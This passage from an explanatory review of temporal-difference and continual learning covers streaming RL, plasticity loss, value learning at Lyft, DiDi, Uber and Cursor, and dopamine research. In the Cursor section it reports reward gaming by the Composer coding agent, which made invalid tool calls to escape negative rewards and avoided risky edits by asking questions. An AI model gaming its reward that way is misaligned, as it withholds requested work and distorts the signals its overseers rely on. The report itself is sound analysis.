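α ← min(α, 1 / (κ max(|δ|, 1) ‖z‖₁))

Multiplying this limit by |δ| and ‖z‖₁ shows that the absolute changes to all the weights in one step add up to at most 1/κ, however large the surprise.

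A later revision of the paper uses a different optimizer, which divides each weight's proposed change by the largest recent change to that weight, so no weight can move by more than α in one step. After a very large correction, ordinary ones have little effect until the optimizer's record of the large one decays.

Elsayed and colleagues tested Stream-X on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, keeping each algorithm's settings the same across tasks. Older streaming methods, and batch methods cut down to one step at a time, performed poorly or diverged. The Stream-X agents learned stably and performed competitively with batch methods. On tasks with a simulated dog, they had the best results so far of any method that doesn't learn a model of the world.

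The success depended on different ingredients in different tasks. When the researchers removed the ingredients one at a time, they found that layer normalization and observation scaling were critical for a simulated humanoid, while the optimizer prevented collapse in a simulated four-legged "ant". Most of the ingredients made little difference in the Atari game Enduro.

Another experiment tested the claim that streaming agents adapt quickly. The ant learned to walk on a floor that switched between good grip and almost none every 2 million steps, without any signal. Over 60 runs, the streaming actor-critic agent recovered after every change. Between its first and fifth visits to each kind of floor, its average return rose by about 850 points with good grip and 1,000 on the slippery floor.

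SAC, with a buffer of a million steps, learned the first floor well but collapsed at the first change and never recovered. Old data could explain the initial collapse but not the failure to recover, because after a million more steps the buffer would have held only new data. Smaller buffers helped only in some periods. PPO, which stores 2,048 steps at a time, avoided a similar collapse but didn't improve from visit to visit. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the advantage comes from dropping the buffer and how much from the other ingredients of Stream-X.

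They also ran the method on hardware. An ant-shaped robot learned to face a target direction over 11 hours in a busy laboratory, while people moved about and the daylight faded. It still had a persistent error after six hours, but the error had almost disappeared by the tenth hour. The part of the network that processed camera images was fixed in advance. In another test, a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory learned to play Pong from the screen image. In a 500,000-step run, it won about 45% of its games over the first 50,000 steps and about 97% over the last 50,000.

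### Learning more from each observation

An agent that uses each step only once should learn as much from it as possible. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, argue that learning from TD errors alone wastes much of the information in each step. They added a second task, in which the network predicts its own internal description of the next five observations. This task is meant to teach the network features that capture how the world changes, which it can then use to estimate values. The agent doesn't use the predictions to plan.

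The two kinds of learning can conflict because they change the same weights. Consecutive observations are also so alike that the prediction task keeps pushing the weights in one direction. To counter this, Nilaksh and colleagues remove from each prediction update the part that points the same way as the average of recent ones. For Stream Q, the Q-learning member of the Stream-X family, they also remove the part along the line of the TD update, so that the prediction task can't directly undo what the agent has just learned about values.

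They tested three streaming agents on 26 Atari games with five runs each. One was QRC(λ), a gradient-TD method for neural networks. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Agent | 40 million frames | With prediction task | 100 million frames | With prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
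| Stream Q | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

These figures include the adjustments to the updates for QRC(λ) and Stream Q. Without these adjustments, the prediction task lowered Stream Q's score at 40 million frames from 0.23 to 0.13. Results varied widely between games and runs. QRC(λ) also had an unusually poor baseline on Atari, which partly explains its large gain. QRC(λ) did much better on two sets of simpler games, and the prediction task still helped there.

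The method keeps a few recent observations, which strict streaming would not allow. This small store can't explain the improvement, because giving streaming DQN a replay buffer of five steps raised its score only from 0.12 to 0.13. Richer internal features are a more likely cause. Nilaksh and colleagues measured the effective rank of the network's internal signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It rose from about 43 to 1,257 in QRC(λ) and from 466 to 913 in Stream Q. In streaming DQN it hardly changed, although the score nearly doubled, so higher effective rank can't fully explain the improvement.

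All these games have fixed rules. The researchers suggest that an agent trained to predict its world might adapt more slowly when that world changes, but they did not test this.

### Adapting robots that already have a policy

Most robots would not start learning from nothing after deployment. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues studied the more practical case in which a robot is trained first and then keeps learning step by step (*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, 2026). In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal. After conventional training with PPO, it learned by streaming for 500,000 steps in the familiar setting. Then a leg jammed, the floor became slippery or the goals moved to a new area, and the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt.

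The researchers paused learning every 10,000 steps and measured the success rate over 50 attempts. The table gives the highest rate each method reached after the change, with its average over the whole period in brackets. AdaptiveObGD is a version of ObGD that, like Adam, also accounts for the usual size of each weight's updates.

| Method | Jammed leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
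| Streaming, Adam | 19% (8%) | 11% (3%) | 3% (0%) |
| Streaming, ObGD | 94% (64%) | 81% (31%) | 42% (11%) |
| Streaming, AdaptiveObGD | 97% (75%) | 66% (18%) | 37% (10%) |
| The same with layer normalization | 86% (54%) | 85% (44%) | 68% (28%) |
| Batch PPO | 41% (11%) | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Original policy, frozen | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The frozen policy was nearly useless after each change. The streaming agents with bounded updates recovered far better than batch PPO. The choice of optimizer mattered more than streaming itself, since streaming with Adam did little better than the frozen policy on two of the three changes.

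The averages are a better guide to typical performance than the peaks, because the highest of 150 measurements in a run is partly luck, just as the highest of many value estimates is. The best method for the moved goals reached 85% at some point but averaged 44%. The comparison is also uncertain because each method had only five runs, the version with layer normalization started from different pretrained weights, and the paper gives the slippery floor's friction as −1.8, although friction can't be negative.

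The results were weaker for robots that handle objects. When the target position moved in a cube-pushing task, the best method reached 78% success but later declined to about 20%. For a humanoid carrying a box with some of its joints impaired, the highest success rate was about 25%, compared with 8% for the frozen policy. Both tasks needed extensive retuning because, with the earlier settings, the policies' performance collapsed before the environment changed. The single set of settings that worked across the Stream-X benchmarks did not work for these tasks.

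### Loss of plasticity

Even an agent whose estimates stay stable may gradually lose its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), starting with image recognition, where they could keep the difficulty constant. A network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 images, and the researchers tested it on 200 new ones.

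The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a simple linear network at every step size tested, and in some cases it did worse. The network had become worse at learning new pairs. This is different from forgetting, because nobody tested it on old ones.

In a second image test, the researchers added new classes to a network's task five at a time until there were 100. The earlier training helped at first, but by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same classes.

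In reinforcement learning, loss of plasticity could be catastrophic even when the environment stayed constant. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant with standard PPO for 50 million steps on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

The networks deteriorated as many units became dormant, almost never producing a signal, and others came to duplicate one another. The weights also kept growing. L2 regularization, which pulls all weights toward zero at each step, often helped, but on the ant task it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

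The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. It rates each unit by a running average of the strength of its signal multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. At intervals, it gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately affect the rest of the network. New units are exempt for a while because they would otherwise rate lowest and be replaced again. In the test with 100 classes, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss. Combined with slight L2 regularization, it kept the ant improving through all 50 million steps.

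Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, normalization and dropout made the loss of plasticity worse. Elsayed and colleagues later found layer normalization important for stable streaming. Layer normalization also gave the best results for two of the three changes to the walking robot. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because there are many kinds of normalization and the later studies measured returns and success rates over fewer changes. Any benefit from normalization probably depends on the rest of the design.

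Vitchutripop and colleagues also tried continual backpropagation on the walking robot. It was the first method to recover noticeably after the goals moved, but it didn't clearly raise the best success rate. It also caused the largest decline during the initial period, before the goals moved.

Anand and Precup point out that this conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning new things arises even when the values are stored in a table. If an agent meets several situations in turn, a shrinking step size gives it an average of their values, while a constant one overwrites the old values each time. Their solution adds two estimates. A permanent part changes slowly and learns what the situations have in common, and a transient part learns quickly by TD and returns to zero when the situation changes. If the delivery robot's lift route were worth 5.4 in quiet months and 3.9 in busy ones, and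 the two were equally common, the permanent part would approach 4.65. The transient part would then only have to learn a correction of 0.75 up or down.

Anand and Precup proved that the permanent part converges to the average value across situations. The proof applies when values are stored in a table and assumes that the agent knows when the situation changes. They also tested a version that isn't told this, but note that the theory of fully continual learning is still poorly understood.

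## Which deployed systems update their values while running

The ride-hailing companies Lyft and DiDi have published accounts of systems that revise learned values by TD while assigning drivers to passengers. Uber also learns values by TD, but from stored records, and retrains once a week. Most language models don't change between releases, but the programming tool Cursor updates its models several times a day from its users' responses, without TD.

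| System | What changes | How often | Learning signal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft driver matching | Expected driver earnings by place and time | Every matching cycle, about 4 seconds | Fares, driver positions, match outcomes | TD on live data |
| DiDi dispatch | Value of each map cell | Every 10 seconds | Smoothed prices, predicted chance of completion | TD on live data |
| Uber driver matching | Network that estimates driver values | Weekly | Records of trips and idle time | TD on stored data |
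| Cursor Tab | Weights of a code-suggestion model | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Policy gradient |
| Cursor Composer | Weights of a coding agent | Up to every 5 hours | Users' responses to its work | Reinforcement learning from user feedback |

The Lyft account dates from 2023 and the DiDi account from 2022, so they are better evidence of what the companies launched than of what they run in late 2026.

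### Lyft's driver matching

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting requests and available drivers, scores the possible pairs, and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft began basing these scores on learned values in 2021. Sending the nearest driver isn't always best because a trip also moves the driver, and a driver who ends up in a quiet suburb may wait a long time for the next fare.

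The value of a state is the money an available driver can expect to earn over the following hours, given the location, time, and nearby supply and demand. All drivers share one value function. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the state's value is the average, $225.

After each round of matching, the program updates the values:

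V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the driver's current state, s′ is the state at the passenger's destination, r is the fare and d is the length of the trip. This is the TD(0) rule, except that the exponent discounts the future more after a long trip. The program treats an unmatched driver as having made a four-second trip with no fare, so waiting gradually lowers the value of a place.

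Suppose the Oakland driver could take a $45 trip to a place worth $200, with γᵈ at 0.95. The target is 45 + 190 = 235, so the TD error is 235 − 225 = +10. A $50 trip of the same length to a place worth $160 has a TD error of 50 + 152 − 225 = −23. Lyft scores each possible match by its TD error, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation, so the $45 trip scores higher. A change in the values can therefore alter the next round of matches.

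Many combinations of place and time have few trips, so a plain table would leave their values poorly estimated. Lyft instead computes each value as a weighted sum of learned numbers for map squares, time periods and vehicle types, with nearer squares weighted more heavily. One trip therefore also changes the estimates for neighbouring places. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a deep network because they did not consider it transparent enough for real-time use in such a critical system.

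The values rise and fall with the market. In Miami, the values for the week of New Year's Eve were at first close to the previous week's. They rose higher when demand increased and drivers became scarce, then returned to about the previous week's levels over the last two days. The reward was the driver's earnings throughout.

### How Lyft tested it

Lyft ran switchback tests, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. The usual test, giving the change to a random half of users, would not have worked because both halves share the same drivers. If the new algorithm spread drivers more evenly around a city, passengers in the other half would benefit too. In the simplified design the paper describes, a computer assigns the periods of the first week at random, and the second week reverses every assignment, so each algorithm runs once at, say, 6 p.m. on Friday.

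The new algorithm took time to have an effect, because it can move drivers only by giving them trips. Most measures took two to three hours to stabilise after a switch between algorithms. Lyft therefore needed test periods of more than four hours, unusually long for the company, and discarded the data from around each switch. The tests ran for a month in all of Lyft's regions.

The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

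These are Lyft's own figures, and the paper gives no margins of error. The test also introduced two changes at once. Unlike the old algorithm, the new one considered the value of where a trip would leave the driver, and it kept updating that value. Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft as evidence for continual learning, but the test can't show how much of the gain came from the updates. To measure that, Lyft would have needed to compare the system with a copy whose values stayed fixed.

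### DiDi's dispatch system

DiDi's earlier systems included one with a table of learned values, deployed in more than twenty cities, and one with a neural network trained offline, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, by Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), describes a later system that learns only from live requests. It keeps one value for each cell of a city map, and every value starts at zero. The state doesn't include the time of day, so the system has to rely on each cell's value rising and falling as rush hour comes and goes.

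Passengers and drivers often cancel, and DiDi's infrastructure could not reliably report the outcome of each match in real time. The system therefore updates a value as soon as it proposes a match, using a predicted probability p that the trip will take place:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[p(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p)γV(s) − V(s)]

Suppose a cell is worth 10, the fare is 4, the destination is worth 8, γ is 0.9 and p is 0.75. The target is 0.75 × 11.2 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.65, so the cell's value goes up. The increase remains even if the passenger then cancels. A separate model trained on past trips estimates p, so any consistent error in that model would carry over into the values.

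For the reward, the researchers replaced each fare with a running average of recent prices in the same cell, so that DiDi's temporary discounts and incentives would not affect the values. The system matches drivers every two seconds but updates the values every ten, because waiting for the slower calculations would delay the matching.

The match score combines the fare, the change in value between the two cells and a penalty for long pickups. The researchers tuned the weights in simulation, and the fare carried more weight early in the day, when the values were based on little data. In one city, the weight on the learned values rose from 57% at the start of the day to 99% at the end, with the rest on the fare. In another, it rose from 24% to 81%.

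The simulations, which replayed real data from three cities, also included something close to the comparison missing at Lyft, because one competing method was a neural network that was trained on historical data and did not update while in use. The table gives each method's gain in total driver income over an algorithm that only minimises pickup distance, averaged over three days.

| Method | City I | City II | City III |
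|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Older online TD method | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| New online TD method | 4.3% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

Each online method beat the fixed network in two of the three cities, though some of the differences were small compared with day-to-day variation. The fixed network did relatively well in City II, where cancellations were most common. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that it had learned from long records where drivers were likely to accept trips, while the online methods had little data in the early hours. The methods differ in more than whether they update, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of freezing the network.

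DiDi then tested a limited version of the system in five cities for two weeks, alternating it with the standard algorithm every three hours. Driver income rose by 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities and by 0.3% in a medium-sized one. Of the two smallest cities, income rose by 0.1% in one and fell by 0.7% in the other, and drivers completed fewer trips in both. The researchers think that looking ahead helps less where drivers and passengers are sparse. The average gain, weighted by the number of requests, was 1.3%. If DiDi's markets take as long to stabilise as Lyft's, the three-hour periods would have understated the effect.

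In late December 2021, DiDi made the system its primary dispatch method in one major international city. The researchers compared the city with 36 others nearby and estimated an improvement of about 5.3%. The figure covers an undisclosed combination of measures over a short period, so it can't be compared directly with the income figures.

By 2026, researchers at DiDi were also working on a dispatch method whose training does not rely on TD. In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that mainstream industrial systems predict whether a driver will accept and whether either side will cancel, then combine these predictions using a "hand-crafted value function", which is a scoring formula that people write and tune rather than a learned estimate of return. GenMatch replaces this sequence with one neural network that generates the assignments, using completed trips as its training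 targets. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements in live tests in five cities in DiDi's international markets.

### Uber's weekly values

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system used in more than 400 cities, which Uber believes is the largest of its kind. The system trains a neural network by TD on records of completed trips and idle time, much as DQN trains on a replay buffer. Idle periods carry a reward of zero, which lowers the value of destinations where drivers tend to sit idle. Uber's matching program then uses these values to rank matches.

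Uber retrains the network every week, so the loop from values to matches to new data runs much more slowly than at Lyft. Uber says online learning is hard in this setting because the system affects people's lives and needs to be stable.

The slower pace makes it easier to check the values. Uber compares the network's estimates with Monte Carlo estimates, which are the average returns drivers earned from each broad area and time. If the two agree less closely, the matching program automatically relies less on the values. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and passenger cancellations fell by 2.2%. The company also uses the values to match and position self-driving cars, and says it is exploring TD learning in real time.

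### Frequent retraining without TD at Cursor

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion the programmer can accept with a keypress. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor uses accepted and rejected suggestions to decide what the model should show and when it should show nothing.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

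0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so making it pays only if the chance is above 25%. The training method, a policy gradient, makes choices with high rewards more likely and choices with low rewards less likely. Each choice counts as complete in itself. The method doesn't bootstrap, so it isn't TD.

The basic policy gradient is valid only for data from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues point out that the training method, and not only changes in the world, creates this need for speed. The weights stay fixed between releases, so Cursor deploys a series of frozen policies, each for a short time.

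The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions probably stayed almost the same, and the improvement came from interrupting people less. As at Lyft, the new system was compared with an older one, not with a frozen copy of itself.

Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor tests the candidate for any significant decline. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

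Composer also learned unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting such requests as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's monitoring showed that the number of edits was falling, and the company changed the reward. In these cases the policy changed in use because the rewards favoured the new behaviour, which can happen without any error in a learned value function.

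### Language-model agents in training

TD does enter the training of some language models. In reinforcement learning for such a model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. With PPO, a critic usually estimates the eventual reward from each unfinished answer, and the training program combines the critic's TD errors into a score for each token, called an advantage:

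Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a critic rates an answer at 0.5 before the first step, 0.6 after it and 0.2 after the second. The answer is wrong after the third step, so the reward is 0. With γ at 1, the TD errors are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. If λ is 0, the first step gets a little credit and the second gets most of the blame. If λ is 1, the first step's advantage is the sum of the errors, −0.5, which equals the final reward minus the critic's first estimate. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and the advantage no longer depends on bootstrapping.

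Several recent methods drop the critic. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If four out of ten answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.4. The correct answers then score +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4, before the method adjusts for the spread of the scores. GRPO uses less memory and computing time because it doesn't need a critic, which is often about as large as the model itself. It also avoids estimating the value of half-finished answers, which is hard when the only reward comes at the end. However, it assigns credit less precisely, because the basic method gives every token in an answer the same score. GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so a model trained with it has not learned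 by TD.

Developers normally use a critic for training and don't need it to run the finished model. Jain writes that most other providers of language models train on static data and release a new model every few months. Between releases, a model can still respond to earlier parts of a conversation, but its weights stay the same. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context could in principle count as continual learning, but leave open whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions led to a result.

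### Stored values around a fixed model

An agent's values can change even when its language model doesn't. Memento and MemRL, two recent research systems, keep the model's weights fixed and store records of past tasks. The agent retrieves some of these records when it meets a new task, and it learns from the outcomes which ones are worth retrieving. In the simplest form of this idea, each record m has a value Q(m), which the program updates after the agent has used it:

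Q(m) ← Q(m) + α(r − Q(m))

With α at 0.1, a record's value of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success (reward 1) or falls to 0.45 after a failure (reward 0). If the prompt has room for only one of two records, one such update can determine which is included, and so change what the agent does.

This rule's target is the finished outcome, so it isn't TD, but it would become TD if the target included the value of a later retrieval. Part of what the agent has learned keeps changing in use, and an engineer who checked only the language model's weights would miss this. The stored values have a practical advantage over weights, because people can list them, compare them with last month's or restore an earlier copy.

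There is little evidence of deployed robots updating their values while they run. Vitchutripop and colleagues, whose walking robot adapted step by step in simulation, say that robots are now mostly trained offline on large datasets.

### The case for learning in deployment

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human-written data can take AI only so far, and that agents should learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's exam results or resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton also call for renewed work on value functions, including ways to estimate them before a long sequence of events has finished. The essay proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments.

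Behdin and colleagues make a narrower argument about agents that still receive a reliable reward after deployment but have too little memory, computing power or training time to find a policy that is best in every situation they might meet. They argue that continuing to learn is better for such an agent than any fixed policy it could reach, and that freezing it wastes information. Computer checkers is an exception, because researchers solved the game in 2007 and a program that already plays perfectly can't improve by learning more.

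Even when both conditions hold, an agent benefits from learning only if its learning rule is good enough. An agent with an ideal rule could use the reward to improve, but a real agent may lose plasticity or collapse, as several described in the previous section did.

One reply to Behdin and colleagues is that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. Behdin and colleagues agree that retraining counts as learning, but object mainly that people decide when it happens, so the agent adapts only to changes that people notice. On this view, Uber's and Lyft's systems differ in degree. Whether weekly updates are enough depends on how fast the market changes. A concert crowd, for example, comes and goes within hours.

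Another reply is that broad training can prepare a fixed policy for most of the conditions it will meet. Behdin and colleagues call such training a good starting point, but say it covers only the conditions it included. Even a robot arm that repeats one task will slowly lose accuracy as its joints wear.

They concede more about rewards. A robot vacuum cleaner may get detailed feedback in the factory and almost none in a home, and a failing sensor can corrupt whatever the agent learns. Cursor had plenty of feedback for Composer and still had to correct its rewards twice, which shows that a reliable reward is hard to get.

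The remaining objection, described earlier, is that a fixed policy is easier to test. Behdin and colleagues respond by proposing testing throughout deployment. They recommend monitoring performance and safety limits, keeping a fallback policy ready, and disturbing the rewards or observations during development to see how the agent handles the changes.

How much testing is practical depends on how the system updates. Cursor can test every version before release because each one stays fixed for long enough. Lyft's values change every few seconds, so its month of experiments tested the learning process under 2021 conditions, not the values in use a year later. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that it is "hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself", and report that an early version did not account for some details of the market and recommended worse matches in a significant number of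 cases. They also write that online reinforcement learning was still mostly limited to games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications.

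## Temporal-difference learning in brains

An animal's brain keeps learning after training ends. A rat, for example, learns which places and sounds lead to food for as long as it lives. This makes brains the best-studied candidates for agents that revise their values for as long as they operate. The evidence that they do this by something like TD learning comes mainly from midbrain neurons that release dopamine.

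### Dopamine and the TD error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' activity fell well below its resting rate when the juice was due.

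The TD error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1 and γ is 1. The monkey can't tell when the next light will come, so the value of waiting for it stays near 0. Training raises the value of the period between the light and the juice from 0 to 1.

| Event | Dopamine neurons | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | Burst | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Light, after training | Burst | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
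| Juice, after training | No change | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| No juice when it is due | Dip | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Neurons that signaled reward itself would have kept responding to the juice. Learning from TD errors also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The rat already fully expects the food, so there is no TD error to learn from.

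The dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. To reproduce it, Schultz and colleagues' model treated each moment after the light as a separate state with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals. Much of the later disagreement is about the assumption that the brain represents each moment separately.

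Recordings can show only that dopamine activity correlates with prediction errors. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to pulses of light, so researchers can trigger dopamine bursts directly. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw neutral images followed by juice. After one image, the researchers also stimulated the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons came to respond more strongly to that image than to one followed by juice alone, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys came to prefer it. Both images led to the same juice, so the extra dopamine activity probably caused these differences.

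However, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats received similar stimulation after various cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that dopamine bursts also drive trained responses directly. If so, behaviour could change during stimulation without any change in a stored value.

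### Learning forwards or backwards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the TD account. In their model, called ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back in memory for what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows ten of the tones, and food never comes without a tone. Only 10% of tones lead to food, but a tone preceded the food 100% of the time, and the animal stores this second figure. To predict how often food will follow a tone, it multiplies the stored 100% by the ratio of rewards to tones, here 10/100, and gets 10%. In this model, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause.

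The researchers compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where support for the TD account was strongest. In one test, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average. Their dopamine response grew, although they drank eagerly from the first drop. Under the TD account, the response should have been largest at first and then weakened slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting. In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a tone that had predicted it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone still triggered dopamine release.

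Jeong and colleagues concede that a TD model with different states might fit their data. They add that researchers can choose the states so freely that the theory is currently impossible to refute.

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* replies that the tests covered only simple versions of TD learning. It cites an experiment in which its author's own group teleported mice towards or away from a reward in virtual reality. Dopamine rose briefly after a forward jump and fell after a backward one, as the difference between successive values would. According to the article, ANCCR does not produce this pattern.

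Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) reported a more direct test in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that one odour led to water 75% of the time, then gave two groups the same number of extra water rewards. The extra water came without warning in one group and after a different odour in the other. Mice that got no warning licked less after the original odour, while the others licked as much as before. The dopamine response to the original odour fell in both groups, but much less in the group that got a warning.

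TD learning explains this through the value of waiting. Suppose the original odour leads to a state worth 0.75, and waiting is worth 0.1. The odour then causes a TD error of 0.65. If unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.35, although the odour predicts as much water as before. The mice in the first group also licked more between odours, as they would if they expected water then. ANCCR subtracts an average rate of events, which was similar for the two groups, so it predicted similar responses. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings and found none that matched the data. Their best TD model included the animal's uncertainty about whether the next trial was about to begin, which the simplest models leave out.

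Two papers from early 2026 support the backward account. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues trained mice to expect sugar after either of two tones (*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, 2026 preprint). One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding to it. When the sugar returned, they relearned the association within a few trials, so the original memory had survived. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but these trials were randomly mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. This group relearned tone A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this because a reward without tone A before it weakens the backward memory. When the researchers suppressed dopamine activity at the tone B rewards, the memory of tone A survived.

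The kind of neural network that Qian's team had used to support the TD account could not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. An older model, in which animals sort their experiences into hidden contexts, could reproduce it but did not predict the effect of suppressing dopamine.

In the other paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar every 60 seconds for some mice and every 600 seconds for others. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn the association at the short interval and 8.8 at the long one, so both groups took about the same total time. A TD learner can match these results if someone makes its step size ten times larger for the 600-second group, but the standard rule gives no reason to do so.

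Neither model explains all of these results. Nobody disputes the bursts and dips that Schultz recorded, and in both models an animal's expectations keep changing with experience. The models differ on what happens when a cue no longer leads to reward. In simple TD learning, the cue loses its value, while in ANCCR the animal may stop responding but keep the memory that made it respond.

### A drug value that keeps rising

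Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effect on other neurons. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of addiction in which a drug causes a positive TD error that learning can't cancel:

δ = max(γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s) + D(s′), D(s′))

R(s′) is the ordinary reward on reaching the new state, d is the time it takes to get there, and D(s′) is the drug's direct effect on the error signal. For ordinary rewards, D is 0. For a drug, D is positive, and the error never falls below D because the rule takes the larger of the two quantities.

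Suppose taking the drug brings an ordinary reward of 1 and ends the episode, with D at 0.5, α at 0.1 and no discounting. If the drug only added 0.5 to the reward, its value would settle at 1.5, where the error is zero. In Redish's model, once the value reaches 1, the error stays at 0.5 and each further use adds 0.05. After another hundred uses the value is 6, although the drug is no more rewarding than at the start. The user's stored value no longer matches the reward, as happened with the delivery robot that overrated the loading bay.

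The model could explain why some people give up more and more for a drug. Redish allowed that biological limits would stop the drug's value from growing forever, but experiments conflicted with some of the model's other predictions. If cocaine always causes a positive error, it should never be fully expected, and a cue that already predicts it should not block learning about a second cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found that the first cue did block learning about the second. In the same year, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues found that most rats chose water sweetened with saccharin over cocaine, even after their cocaine use had escalated. If cocaine's value had kept rising, it should eventually have exceeded the value of the saccharin. In 2008 Redish and two colleagues described ten ways in which decision-making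 can make people vulnerable to addiction, so an error that learning can't cancel was no longer the whole explanation.

### Habits and outcome devaluation

In Redish's model, a drug user acts on a cached value, a stored estimate that the brain uses without recalculating what the outcome is worth now. Psychologists test for cached values by making an outcome less desirable and checking whether the animal still works for it.

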